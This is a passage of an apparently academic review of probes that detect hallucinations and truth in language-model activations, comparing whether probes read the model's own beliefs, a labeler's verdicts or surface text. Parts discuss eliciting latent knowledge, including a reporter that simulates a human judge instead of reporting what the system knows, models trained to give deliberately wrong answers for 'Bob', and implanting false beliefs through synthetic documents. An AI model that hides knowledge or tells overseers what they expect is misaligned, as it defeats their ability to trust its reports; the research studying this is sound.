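This view is older than search-based labels. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) had models propose an answer and then estimate the probability that it was correct, called P(True). They also trained models to predict P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer, without reference to any particular answer. The models did well at both tasks, although P(IK) was poorly calibrated on new kinds of task. P(IK) also rose when the prompt contained a relevant source or a hint, which suggests that it depended on the information available to the model and not only on the difficulty of the question.

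Azaria and Mitchell applied the idea to activations in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (2023). Their classifiers, trained on activations, separated true statements from false ones more accurately than output probabilities did, according to *Detection Without Correction* (Roy, Misra and colleagues, 2026).

In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) made the bolder claim that a model may encode the right answer and still keep giving a wrong one. They first improved the probes by reading activations at the words that decide whether an answer is correct, such as "Göttingen". On TriviaQA, the probe for the chat version of Mistral-7B reached an AUC of 0.85 at these words, compared with 0.71 at the last token of the answer and 0.75 for the best measure based on output probabilities.

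They then sampled 30 answers to each question and used the probe to choose one. This hardly helped on questions the model usually answered correctly. The large gains, of 30 to 40 percentage points in some cases, came on questions where the model showed no preference for the right answer, for example because it gave a right and a wrong answer about equally often.

Other results in the same work limit the claim. A probe trained on one task rarely outperformed a simple measure based on output probabilities when tested on another task, unless both tasks needed similar skills, such as recalling facts. Orgad and colleagues conclude that models have several "skill-specific" ways of encoding truth, so a probe for one may reveal little about the others.

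They also trained probes to recognize kinds of error. The probes identified questions on which the model gave more than ten different answers with AUCs of 0.84 to 0.90, but the AUCs were only 0.59 to 0.67 for questions on which it kept repeating the same wrong answer. The activations thus indicate scattered guessing far more clearly than consistent error, which would be expected if much of the signal is doubt. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) likewise concludes that internal states mainly reflect the recall of knowledge rather than truthfulness.

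### A larger model's certainty as the label

In all this work, the labels came from known answers. Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*, came closer to current practice by using a larger model to label the data for probes on a smaller one. They wanted to separate two reasons a model may be unsure of the next word. After "Vänern is the largest lake in", it may be unsure because it lacks a fact (epistemic uncertainty). After "Vänern is", it may be unsure because many continuations are good and no further knowledge would single one out (aleatoric uncertainty).

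Ahdritz and colleagues had no direct way to label epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty in ordinary text, so they used the larger model's certainty as a stand-in. At each position in a text, both models assign a probability to every possible next token. Certainty is measured by the entropy of these probabilities, calculated as for semantic entropy but over single tokens and in bits (using base-2 logarithms). If the small model gives four countries a probability of 1/4 each, its entropy is 2 bits. If the larger model gives one country 0.98 and another 0.02, its entropy is about 0.14 bits. In the main experiment, they kept only tokens for which the small model's entropy was between 2 and 3 bits. They treated the small model's uncertainty as epistemic if the larger model's entropy was below 0.2 bits, and as roughly aleatoric if the larger model's entropy was within 0.1 bits of the small model's.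 They dropped all other tokens. The larger model had no web access, and the labels did not depend on whether its predictions were correct.

The narrow range for the smaller model matters because the two models' entropies are strongly correlated, so without it a probe could predict the larger model's certainty by reading the smaller model's. Ahdritz and colleagues also balanced the two classes so that the same tokens came just before the target in each. For the LLaMA models, they used Wikipedia articles created after the training data ended, so that the larger model could not have memorized them.

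The table gives the AUCs of linear probes trained on these Wikipedia articles and tested on several kinds of text. The right column is for the best threshold on the small model's own entropy.

| Small and large model | Wikipedia | Computer code | European Parliament | Stack Exchange questions | Entropy threshold, Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B and 30B | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.54 |
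| LLaMA 7B and 65B | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.54 |
| Pythia 1.4B and 12B | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.59 |

Leaving out the intermediate cases makes the task easier. When Ahdritz and colleagues included them, linear probes for the 7B and 65B pair scored between 0.80 and 0.83, still far above the entropy-threshold baseline. Adding a hidden layer to the probe made no difference on Wikipedia for the LLaMA pairs and raised the Pythia score from 0.87 to 0.90. These results support the argument from capacity.

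Changing the labeler also made little difference. A linear probe trained on the 30B model's labels had an AUC of 0.90 on that model's labels and 0.87 on the 65B model's. The probe evidently learned more than the 30B model's quirks, although the two larger models share most of their training data and could share quirks too.

The researchers also looked for the signal without labels. They took one of the small model's own guesses, put it in the prompt as if it came from another document, and then repeated the original prompt. For example, the model would read "Vänern is the largest lake in Norway", then a marker for a new document, then "Vänern is the largest lake in". They expected a model that lacks the fact to copy the guess, and a model choosing among many good continuations to ignore it. They tried several guesses and used the lowest resulting entropy as the score. For LLaMA 7B, this score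 predicted the larger model's certainty with AUCs of 0.68 to 0.71, compared with 0.52 to 0.56 for the small model's original entropy. The method failed on Pythia, with AUCs of 0.53 and 0.54.

Ahdritz and colleagues interpret these results as evidence that language models "naturally contain internal representations of different types of uncertainty", and that in this sense models know what is knowable. The LLaMA result without labels especially supports the subject-state reading, because the small model's own behavior reveals the distinction without a probe.

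But these probes may detect something rather far from knowledge. Since the small model is about equally unsure in both classes, the difference between the classes lies mostly in the text. A reader who has never heard of Vänern can see that "is the largest lake in" must be followed by one particular place. The researchers showed that the preceding token alone was not enough to predict the label (AUC 0.54), but they had no baseline that used the whole text. They also found that Pythia's first layer already contained enough information for the task, and they regard that layer as a rough upper bound on what shallow cues can achieve. Using less trained versions of the small Pythia model had no clear effect on the probes' performance on Wikipedia. This would be odd if the probes depended heavily on what the model had learned, though Ahdritz and colleagues suggest that a weaker model may also leave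 more easy cases in the data.

The experiment therefore gives good evidence that a small model's activations can predict a larger model's certainty, but much weaker evidence that those activations contain a stance on whether a given claim is true.

### Directions that exist before any labels

Ferrando and colleagues provide better evidence that the relevant signal is already in the model. They used sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that learn to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Training an autoencoder requires only activations, not labels for truth or knowledge. They then searched the Gemma 2 dictionaries for directions that distinguish familiar names from unfamiliar ones.

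To decide which entities the model knew, they asked it about nearly 35,000 basketball players, films, cities and songs and checked its answers against Wikidata, a public database. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two details right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They then compared how often each direction was active on known and unknown entities, and chose the directions that best separated the two across all four types. One was active on "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", and another on "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men".

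The labels here were used for little more than choosing directions from an existing list, whereas an ordinary probe's direction is learned from labels. The labels also reflected what Gemma could recall, and there was no stronger model to imitate. So there is good reason to think these directions represent something about Gemma.

The researchers next tested whether the chat version of the model uses them. Steering means adding a multiple of a direction d to the activation h while the model runs:

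new h = h + αd

They did this on 100 questions about unknown entities, at the last token of the name and at the tokens that end the user's instruction. Adding the "unknown" direction made Gemma 2 2B refuse almost every time. Adding the "known" direction reduced refusals only slightly, but in one example it led the model to invent details about Wilson Brown, a nonexistent player it had declined to discuss. Refusals fell sharply when the researchers altered the model's weights so that no part of it could write along the "unknown" direction. They also compared these effects with those of ten random directions from the dictionary, applied in the same way.

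They also traced part of the mechanism. Some attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, copy details such as a singer's name from a song title to the place where the model writes its answer. Adding the "unknown" direction reduced the weight these heads gave to the title, and adding the "known" direction increased it. The directions affect whether the model retrieves facts, as well as whether it refuses.

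However, the intervention was drastic, since the amount added was about twice the size of the activation itself, and the effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. The directions also show only whether the model recognizes an entity, not whether it believes any particular claim about it. Ferrando and colleagues came somewhat closer to detecting belief with a direction in another Gemma chat model, which separated questions the model would answer correctly from those it would get wrong with an AUC of 0.73. In ordinary text, this direction was active in sentences about undisclosed information, such as a news report that the cause of a fire was still under investigation. The model may therefore use one general concept of "unknown" for its own ignorance and for other people's.

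### Steering along a probe's direction

Herrmann and Levinstein's standard of use suggests the same test for ordinary probes, which is to steer along the probe's direction and check whether the model's behavior changes.

Roy and colleagues ran such a test on seven models, from GPT-2 Small (117 million parameters) to Qwen2.5-7B. Each model answered 500 TriviaQA questions. The researchers trained linear probes to separate correct from incorrect answers, using activations from just before the answer and from its early tokens. They then calculated the difference between the average activations for the two classes and added it to the activation just before the answer, at the layer where the probe worked best. They tried three strengths in each direction, up to three standard deviations. No wrong answer became right in any of the 42 combinations of model and strength. Steering at the final layer,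 or sampling answers randomly instead of always taking the most likely token, also corrected no answers.

The probes were rather weak, with AUCs from 0.58 to 0.73. In all five models with at least 410 million parameters, the probabilities the model assigned to the words it wrote predicted errors better than the probe did. The gap was largest for Pythia-6.9B, where the probe's AUC was 0.660 and the output probabilities' was 0.761. Replacing the linear probe with a small neural network raised the AUC by only about one percent.

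In some of the larger models, the probe worked best before the model had written anything. For Pythia-1.4B, its AUC fell from 0.663 before the answer to 0.580 four tokens later. Since there is no answer yet to judge true or false, the early signal must reflect something about the question or the model's chances of answering it, much like P(IK).

Goel and colleagues studied use differently, by asking whether a model that has registered an error acts on it. They wrote 500 arithmetic problems with two to four steps and planted wrong results in earlier steps, such as a number one too high or ten times too large. They then had four Qwen and Llama models continue from the faulty step, and also tested one of the models in an extended reasoning mode. Linear probes distinguished faulty contexts from clean ones with AUCs of 0.985 to 0.997. But the same probes could not predict which planted errors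 would lead to a wrong final answer, with AUCs between 0.47 and 0.53. Outside the reasoning mode, the models never hedged in their answers.

The researchers also used the probe as an alarm to trigger changes in the text. Asking Qwen2.5-3B to check its work changed none of 65 results. Having it redo the faulty step fixed 21 answers but made 16 others wrong. Across models, redoing the step cut the share of cases that set off the alarm from 96–100 percent to 32–39 percent, without a matching gain in accuracy. The researchers rightly claim only that the error can be decoded from the activations, not that it causes the wrong answers.

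Both halves of this result are weaker than they look. An answer counted as a failure only if the model had solved the clean version of the problem, and the models solved only 23 to 31 percent of the clean problems. On most problems, then, the planted error could not produce a recorded failure, whether or not the model had registered it. Also, if a probe correctly gives almost every faulty context a high score, its scores vary little across those contexts, which limits what else they can predict.

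Detection reached an AUC of about 0.91 using only the average of the initial token vectors, before the model's first layer. That average depends only on which tokens the text contains, so a classifier could have achieved most of the probe's detection performance without running the model. The later layers may still contain something more abstract. Probes trained without off-by-one errors detected them with AUCs of 0.92 to 0.99, even though such errors are the hardest to spot from the numbers alone.

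### What a failure of steering leaves open

Roy and colleagues steered the model along the probe's direction, and this corrected none of its wrong answers. That result counts against one version of the subject-state reading, because if the direction controlled whether the model retrieves the right answer, we would expect at least some wrong answers to improve. The researchers suggest that the direction may accompany hallucination without causing it, or that steering at one layer and one position may be the wrong kind of intervention.

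Roy and colleagues may also have measured the wrong outcome, because they counted only correct answers. If the direction represents doubt, making a model more doubtful about "Göttingen" might lead it to hedge or decline, but it would not supply "Erlangen" if the model had never learned it. Six of their seven models had no chat training, so those models probably had little tendency to decline. Ferrando and colleagues counted refusals in a chat model and found a large effect. Prasad and colleagues' results on Gemma also suggest that a model usually has no good replacement for a claim that its probe flags.

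The exact zero is puzzling. With random sampling, some wrong answers should become right by luck, since Orgad and colleagues found that a model gives both right and wrong answers to many TriviaQA questions. Roy and colleagues don't report how many answers changed at all under steering, or how steering along a random direction would have affected them. Without those results, it is hard to tell whether the model doesn't use the direction or the steering had too little effect on the output.

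Even if a well-executed intervention failed, that would not show that the probe reads something other than the subject model's state. Moving a thermometer's needle does not warm the room, but the needle still measures the temperature. Similarly, a probe may read a by-product of the model's belief that later layers do not use. A successful intervention is also ambiguous, because a large enough push can disrupt a model in ways unrelated to what the direction normally does, which is why the random directions in the Gemma experiment matter.

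Supporters of this view can also point to the evidence for hidden knowledge, which suggests that what a model knows is only weakly linked to what it writes. Orgad and colleagues suggest that mechanisms favoring likely words may override those favoring true ones. A weak link would also help explain why Prasad and colleagues got better corrections when they selected them with probes than with Gemma's own ratings.

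Some steering experiments have also had positive results. Roy and colleagues themselves cite earlier work by Li and colleagues, who improved accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, by shifting activations toward "truth" directions. Duan, Yang and Tam (2024) report in *Do LLMs Know about Hallucination?* that guidance from LLaMA models' activations could reduce hallucinations.

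None of the steering experiments described here used a probe trained on verdicts from a labeler with search. A fair test of such a probe would use a chat model, count hedges and retractions as well as corrections, and compare the effects with those of random directions of the same size.

Without a positive result of that kind, the reply that a model may not use some of what it knows lets a signal count as the model's belief even when the model never uses it. That makes it hard to rule out counting other information in the activations that happens to predict a verdict as belief too, including cues about what a checker is likely to reject.

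## The case that the probe predicts the labeler's verdict

The labeler reading starts from the training objective, which rewards a probe for predicting verdicts from Claude or Gemini, whatever the subject model believes.

### What the score estimates

Take one activation h, and suppose the labeler returns "not supported" for a fraction q of the claims that produce it. If the probe gives these claims the score p, its average loss on them is

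−[q log p + (1 − q) log(1 − p)]

The slope of this expression with respect to p is (p − q)/(p(1 − p)). It is negative when p is below q and positive when p is above q, so the loss is smallest when p equals q. The ideal probe therefore computes

p(h) = P(verdict = "not supported" | h)

A real probe only approximates this, because two claims almost never produce exactly the same activation and a linear probe can use only a weighted sum of the activation's values. But if training converges without a penalty on large weights, a linear probe's mean score over the training claims equals the share of them that the labeler rejected. Gemini rejected 23 percent of Gemma's claims, so a probe trained on those verdicts would have a mean score of 0.23. A stricter labeler that rejected 40 percent of the same claims would raise the mean to 0.40 without any change in Gemma.

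The labeler's rules also affect what the score means. The probes that Obeso and colleagues trained estimate the chance that Claude will reject a detail or fail to confirm it. The probes for Gemma estimate the chance that Gemini will reject a claim on both of its checks. Neither score is the chance that the subject model doubts the claim, or quite the chance that the claim is false.

Changing the labeler changes the probe in practice too. In *From Signals to Transfer*, Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026) labeled Qwen-3-8B's answers to three sets of factual questions in three ways: by word overlap with a reference answer, by an automatic measure of factual consistency called AlignScore, and by a Gemini model's judgment. Probes trained on Gemini's labels consistently had the highest AUCs. This only weakly supports the labeler reading, because poor labels would also make it harder for training to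 find the subject model's own state.

The derivation has a similar weakness, because it applies to any probe trained on labels. The probes that Gekhman and colleagues trained on known answers predict an answer key in the same sense.

### What a search cannot pass on

The subject model computes h from the text so far and its own weights, so Claude's searches have no effect on h. The searches affect w and b during training, through the verdicts, but after training w and b are the same for every claim. The probe therefore scores a new claim without using anything Claude would find by searching for that claim. If two claims produce the same activation, they get the same score, even if a search would confirm one and refute the other.

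The probe can therefore acquire the labeler's knowledge only as regularities learned in training. Suppose a subject model strongly recalls 100 claims and is 98 percent sure of each, but the labeler rejects 10 of them. If the activations don't separate those 10 from the other 90, the best probe gives every claim a score of 0.10. Its average loss is about 0.33, compared with about 0.41 for a probe that gives every claim 0.02 to match the model's own doubt. Training therefore moves the scores toward the labeler's rejection rate rather than the model's doubt. But the probe still can't separate the 10 rejected claims from the rest, so its AUC within this group is 0.5.

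Now suppose that 20 of the 100 claims give exact dates, that 8 of the 10 rejected claims are among them, and that the activations show which claims give exact dates. The best probe scores the dates at 0.40 and the other claims at 0.025, and its AUC within the group rises to 0.83. From the labeler's searches, the probe has learned only a rejection rate for exact dates. It cannot distinguish the 8 wrong dates from the other 12. Its score estimates how often the labeler rejects a kind of claim, and the subject model's activations limit which kinds the probe can tell apart.

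A result from Obeso and colleagues is consistent with this account. They ran probes attached to five models on text from all five, and every probe did better on text from smaller models than from larger ones. They suggest this is because larger models make correct claims that a smaller model lacks the knowledge to verify. Claude supplied all the verdicts, so a probe that had absorbed Claude's knowledge should not have had this difficulty. But larger models may also make subtler mistakes, which would be harder for any probe to catch.

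The number of labels also limits how much a probe can learn from them. A yes-or-no verdict carries at most one bit of information, so 256 verdicts carry at most 256 bits, enough to store about 32 letters of plain text. Srey and colleagues found that probes on Qwen-3-8B were already useful after 128 to 256 labeled examples, and that more examples brought only modest gains for the most informative features. So few labels can't add many facts about the world to a probe, but they can determine which existing differences among the activations it uses.

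### Facts that a probe could memorize

This limit has exceptions, because a probe can memorize some of the labeler's findings if the same people and places appear in both training and testing. If thirty training answers say that Noether was born in Göttingen and Claude rejects the claim each time, a probe might learn that verdict and flag the claim in a new answer, even if the subject model firmly believes it.

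A linear probe can memorize some of the labeler's verdicts. With 4,096 inputs, it can fit almost any pattern of labels on up to 4,097 activations. Obeso and colleagues trained the probes for their two Llama models on far more marked phrases than that, so the probes could not have memorized most of them, but they could have learned the verdicts on a few names that came up often. A linear probe also only adds up separate contributions. It can learn that claims about Noether tend to be wrong, or claims about Göttingen, but it can learn that this pairing is wrong only if the subject model's activations already represent the pairing. A LoRA probe can learn more because its added weights, which usually number in the millions, can build a representation of the pairing that the original model lacked.

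The standard check is to split the data by entity, so that all the claims about Noether are in the same set, either training or test. A much lower AUC on this split than on a random split of the same size would suggest that the probe had relied on remembered verdicts. Obeso and colleagues tested on held-out prompts, which is a weaker safeguard because many LongFact++ prompts share a topic and the same names may come up in several of them.

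Their other results make it unlikely that memory explains much. The MATH problems contain few names to remember. If LoRA probes did better than linear ones mainly by memorizing entities, their advantage should have shrunk on HealthBench's medical questions, which the probes weren't trained on. For Llama-3.1-8B, the advantage was 0.040 AUC on both LongFact and HealthBench. For Llama-3.3-70B, it was 0.038 on LongFact and 0.033 on HealthBench.

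Some recent work uses stricter splits. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) trains truth probes on three subject areas and tests them on a fourth, rotating through all four. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) holds out whole sentence structures for testing. In one case, a model with 0.6 billion parameters answered "yes" on all 1,200 trials, half of which called for "no". A probe on the same model reached an AUC of 0.964 on the held-out structures. Memorized examples can't easily explain that result, and neither can the model's identical answers.

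Testing whether a larger probe does its own computation is harder. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) used an attention probe to predict DeepSeek-R1's final answers to multiple-choice questions. The probe was right 88 percent of the time, compared with 32 percent for a linear probe. An identical attention probe trained on random labels scored 28 percent, roughly chance, and the paper concludes that the successful probe only reads out information already present. But even a powerful probe would do badly on real answers after training on random labels, because those labels contain no information about the answers. A better test for memorization would assign each entity a random verdict, label every training claim about the entity with that verdict, and check whether the probe reproduces it in new sentences. Srey and colleagues also found that more complex probes generally did worse than linear ones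 on new datasets, possibly because they had learned patterns specific to the training data.

### Translating the subject or simulating the judge

The best-known argument for expecting a probe to predict its judge comes from the example of the diamond in the vault. Christiano and colleagues picture the AI system's understanding as a network of linked variables, such as where the diamond is and whether anyone has tampered with the camera. The direct translator reads its answers off these variables, while the human simulator uses only the video the system predicts. Because people produced the training answers by watching videos, Christiano and colleagues call the simulator "in some sense the correct way to produce labels".

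One remedy is to use a better-informed judge. Christiano and colleagues consider having the vault's operator answer the questions, because an operator who has just tampered with the camera knows that the picture is false. They also consider giving people AI assistants that help them understand the system's plans. In each case, they describe a reporter that fits the new answers by simulating the better-informed judge, but still fails when the system exploits something the judge doesn't understand. Giving a labeler web search similarly makes the labels more accurate, but they still don't record what the subject model believes.

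A labeler with search usually knows more than the subject model, whereas in the diamond story the system knows more than the judge. Llama doesn't have the web pages that Claude finds, so no probe on Llama can fully simulate Claude. This removes the most alarming version of the problem, in which the system knows better on almost every difficult question but the reporter repeats the judge's mistaken view.

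But after the reversal, the translator loses points when the subject model is wrong and the labeler is right, as well as when the labeler is wrong. If Llama firmly believes that Noether was born in Göttingen, a probe that translates this belief faithfully gives the claim a low score, but Claude's correct verdict is "not supported", so training penalizes the probe. Christiano and colleagues note in passing that the translator would lose points whenever the human operator used a trick that also fooled the AI. This is a side issue in their story, but in data meant to train a hallucination probe, it could affect a large share of the rejected claims. Even perfect labels would then push training away from pure translation and toward anything else that predicts rejection.

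A second worry is that the subject model might already contain part of a simulation of Claude, even though a linear probe is much too small to contain one. Christiano and colleagues discuss how a reporter might reuse the system's own model of human behavior instead of building a new one. Language models train on corrections, book reviews, fact-checks and arguments about sources, so Llama may well represent whether a careful reader would accept a claim. A linear probe could read that representation directly.

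Usually this would make no difference. If Llama believes that Noether was born in Erlangen, it should also expect a checker to confirm it. The belief and the expectation differ when Llama expects the checker to be misled or to find nothing. Suppose Llama correctly recalls the street where Noether grew up, from a source no longer online. A probe for Llama's belief would give the claim a low score, and a probe for Llama's expectation of the checker would give it a high one. The high score would still reflect something in Llama's own state, but it would not show what Llama believes about the street.

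*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) tries to use this ability. It trains a language model under evaluators of varying quality, tells the model how good each evaluator is, and then asks it to behave as it would under an ideal one. The method depends on the model learning how better and worse evaluators differ, and a model that has learned this has the kind of representation that a probe might detect instead of the model's beliefs.

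The other remaining concern is errors in the labels. Christiano and colleagues suggest that if 10,000 examples were enough to learn the honest reporter, error rates well below one in 10,000 would be safe. Claude's labels are wrong far more often than that.

Finally, if the subject model knows more about some questions than any available labeler, the probe would still have to learn from claims that a labeler can check. Good performance on those claims can't show whether the probe will work on claims that no labeler can check.

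### Models that answer differently for Alice and Bob

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) built a small experimental version of this problem. They trained eight language models on each of twelve sets of two-choice questions, for 96 models in all. Each model learned to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make a systematic mistake when the name was "Bob". In the addition questions, for instance, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so the model should call 12 + 34 = 56 "false" for Alice and "true" for Bob.

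The researchers then trained linear probes on prompts with Alice's name, where the correct answer, Alice's answer and the model's output are the same. They tested the probes on prompts with Bob's name, where the model's output is often wrong. Only a probe that had learned to detect the model's upcoming output, rather than the correct answer, would match Bob's answers.

They measured success as the share of a performance gap that the probe recovered:

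share recovered = (AUC − floor)/(ceiling − floor)

The AUC measures how well the probe separates true answers from false ones. The floor comes from a probe trained on Bob's answers in Bob's prompts, and the ceiling from a probe trained on correct answers in Alice's prompts. The best method recovered 89 percent of the gap between them. In a harder test, Mallen and colleagues trained the probes only on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. The best method had an AUC of 0.79, compared with a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87, and recovered 75 percent of the gap.

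These results support the subject-state reading. The models' activations contained the correct answer even when the models gave a different one, and probes trained on easy, checkable questions could find that answer on hard ones. In terms of the diamond story, the probes behaved more like translators than like predictors of the models' output.

Mallen and colleagues also ran the experiment in reverse. They trained probes on Bob's answers in Bob's prompts and tested them in Alice's, where the model answers correctly. These probes did not switch to the model's correct output either, but tended to keep predicting Bob's answers. The researchers take the two experiments together as evidence that the models represent knowledge independently of the name in the prompt. The reversed experiment is also the clearest support here for the labeler reading, because a linear probe learned the systematic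 mistakes in its labels and repeated them when the model was answering correctly.

Both results have limited bearing on search-based labels. Mallen and colleagues had trained each model to produce Bob's mistakes, so its activations could be expected to represent them, but nobody trained Llama to produce Claude's mistakes. Many of Bob's mistakes also depend on very simple features, such as whether a sentence contains a negative word, which a probe could detect without any representation of Bob's opinions. The models were small by current standards, at 410 million to 12 billion parameters, and answered only two-choice questions.

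Probes on the middle layers were the most reliable at finding the correct answer in Bob's prompts, while probes on later layers sometimes followed the model's output instead. If the same pattern holds for Llama, the probes that Obeso and colleagues attached near its last layer may be reading activations in which information about the model's output has begun to replace information about the correct answer. This problem would be less likely to affect Prasad and colleagues' classification probe, which is near the middle of Gemma.

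### Probes that learn without a labeler

If labels bring in the labeler's point of view, one response is to train the probe without them. Burns, Ye and colleagues introduced contrast-consistent search to do this in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). They reasoned that few features of a model's activations other than truth would take opposite values for a statement and its negation, so a probe trained only for consistency and confidence might find the model's own view of what is true.

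The method was right 71.2 percent of the time on average across five models and ten sets of questions. The models' own answers, corrected for bias toward one answer, were right 67.2 percent of the time, and probes trained on labels were right 83.7 percent of the time. Burns and colleagues also tried to mislead the models by starting each prompt with questions and wrong answers. This didn't affect most of the models, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4 to 70.9 percent, while the accuracy of the probe on its activations rose slightly, from 82.1 to 83.8 percent. They saw this as early evidence that a probe can find what a model knows when its output is wrong. But they also found that the models behaved much the same when the opening answers were correct. The prompts may therefore have lowered UnifiedQA's accuracy because they were unusual, rather than by leading it to say things it "knew"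 to be false.

Burns and colleagues acknowledge that the method can work only if the model is able to judge whether a statement is true and does so as it reads. Farquhar and colleagues identify a more basic problem, proving that the training objective doesn't favor truth over other yes-or-no properties. They then test which properties the method finds in practice.

In one experiment with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, researchers added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about movie reviews. The probes' accuracy at telling whether a review was positive fell to chance, and many probes instead detected which word had been added, some perfectly. In another experiment, the prompt described Alice as an expert on reviews and then gave her opinion, which the researchers had chosen at random. The probes learned to predict Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment.

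A subtler version never gave Alice's opinion on the text being classified. The prompt showed her classifying other texts by topic. She was correct except on texts about companies, which she always misclassified because she disliked capitalism. On texts about companies, nearly half of the probes predicted the answer Alice would have given. These probes differed from the rest only in their random starting weights. Other unsupervised methods handled this version better.

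Farquhar and colleagues do not claim to have found a representation of Alice's beliefs. In the experiment with her explicit opinion, the probe may only have detected whether the word "positive" or "negative" in that opinion matched the word at the end of the prompt. An instruction-tuned version of another model showed a similarly clear effect only when the prompt repeated the opinion several times. Mallen and colleagues reported somewhat more favorable results for contrast-consistent search. It seldom switched to following the model's output, but it recovered only 54 percent of the gap on Bob's hard questions, and 15 percent when trained on all the examples together.

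Without a labeler, a probe can still find things other than the subject model's belief. Labels helped in these experiments because they trained the probe to detect the review's sentiment rather than Alice's opinion or a random word. But Farquhar and colleagues also point out that nobody has a well-defined way to label what a model knows, as opposed to what people think it knows, so anyone who trains a probe on labels has to use somebody's judgment of the facts instead.

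### Changing the belief and keeping the labels

Much of this evidence is from 2022 and 2023, but later work also supports the idea that training labels determine which of a model's representations a probe finds. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* compares a probe for truth with one that separates false claims people believed in a particular era from other false claims. The two probes' directions are nearly perpendicular, so a model can represent whether people believed a claim separately from whether it is true.

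Changing only what the subject model believes is a harder test of the labeler reading. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) did this in *Believe It or Not*, mainly with Llama-3.3-70B. They had a language model write about 40,000 documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that treated a false claim as true, for example that cakes usually bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. They then trained Llama on these documents, mixed with ordinary web text. In most cases, Llama then used the false claim in related tasks and defended it when another model argued against it.

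Slocum and colleagues also applied truth probes trained on ordinary true and false statements, and these often rated the implanted falsehoods as true. In those cases the probe's output followed the change in the model, even though the facts and any competent labeler's verdict had stayed the same. The exceptions were claims that contradicted basic knowledge, such as a law of gravity with an inverse cube instead of an inverse square, which the model's activations still distinguished from real knowledge.

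This is strong evidence that a probe trained on labels can read the subject model's own state. But the training statements were ordinary facts, most of which Llama probably knew, so the labels rarely differed from Llama's beliefs, and training did little to push the probe away from translation. Verdicts on a model's hallucinations differ from its beliefs much more often.

The same experiment would work with a probe trained on Claude's verdicts. Researchers could take a model that knows Noether was born in Erlangen, implant the belief that she was born in Göttingen, and compare the probe's scores for "born in Göttingen" before and after. The sentence and Claude's verdict on it would not change. If the score fell, the probe's prediction of Claude's verdict would have to depend on what the subject model believes.

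## The case that the probe reads surface features of the text

If researchers implanted a false birthplace for Noether in a model and the probe's score for "born in Göttingen" didn't change, the probe might be imitating Claude, or it might be responding to the sentence itself, which would be the same before and after the implant. Under this second explanation, the probe has learned which kinds of text tend to contain errors and uses nothing else from the activations.

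Error rates do differ a lot between kinds of text. Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, found that Llama-3-8B correctly answered 73 percent of the yes-or-no questions in the trivia collection Mintaka, but only 40 percent of those that asked for a number. Answer keys can create such differences too. Another collection, ParaRel, lists physics as the only correct answer for Daniel Bernoulli's field, so a model that answers "mathematics" is marked wrong, although Bernoulli worked in both. A probe can improve its score just by learning that answers to questions about people's fields are often marked wrong.

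A probe can reach a respectable AUC by detecting even one surface feature that correlates with the labeler's verdicts. Suppose half of all claims are about obscure people, and the labeler rejects 40 percent of those claims and 10 percent of the rest. Out of 200 claims, 50 are rejected and 150 are supported, which gives 7,500 pairs of one rejected and one supported claim. A probe that detects only whether the person is obscure ranks 3,600 pairs correctly and ties on 3,300. Ties count half, so its AUC is (3,600 + 1,650)/7,500 = 0.70. The activations also encode the topic, the type of question, the length of the text and any dates in it, and a linear probe can easily combine several of these features.

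### What control tasks can rule out

Researchers who study how models represent grammar met a similar problem earlier. If a probe can tell nouns from verbs, the activations may represent grammar, or the probe may simply have memorized that "table" is usually a noun. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how easily a probe can memorize. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, one of 45, and kept it the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn these labels only by recognizing each word and remembering its label. They called this a control task and defined

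selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

On activations from ELMo, an older language model, a linear probe reached 97.2 percent on the real task and 71.2 percent on the control task, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units reached 97.3 percent on the real task but 92.8 percent on the control task. Its selectivity was only 4.5 points, so its success is much weaker evidence that ELMo represents grammar. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units raised the selectivity to 16.6 points with almost no loss of accuracy.

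For a hallucination probe, the equivalent control task assigns a random verdict to each person or place. It can rule out that the probe memorized names, but not that it relies on surface features. A probe that detects obscure names would fail the control task, because random verdicts are unrelated to obscurity, but would do well on the real verdicts, so its selectivity would be high. When the target is truth, high selectivity therefore shows only that the activations encode something correlated with the verdicts. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, goes further and treats high selectivity as a sign that the activations encode the target property itself.

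Hewitt and Liang's linear probe for part of speech was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 percent), but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). They suggest that words are easier to identify from the first layer, and that the probe uses a word's identity as a clue to its part of speech.

Other researchers doubt that control tasks measure the probe alone. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that a lookup table with no learned parameters can do very well on them by returning the label each word had in training. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), replacing a trained model's activations with random ones substantially lowered accuracy on a control task, so the score depends on the activations as well as the probe.

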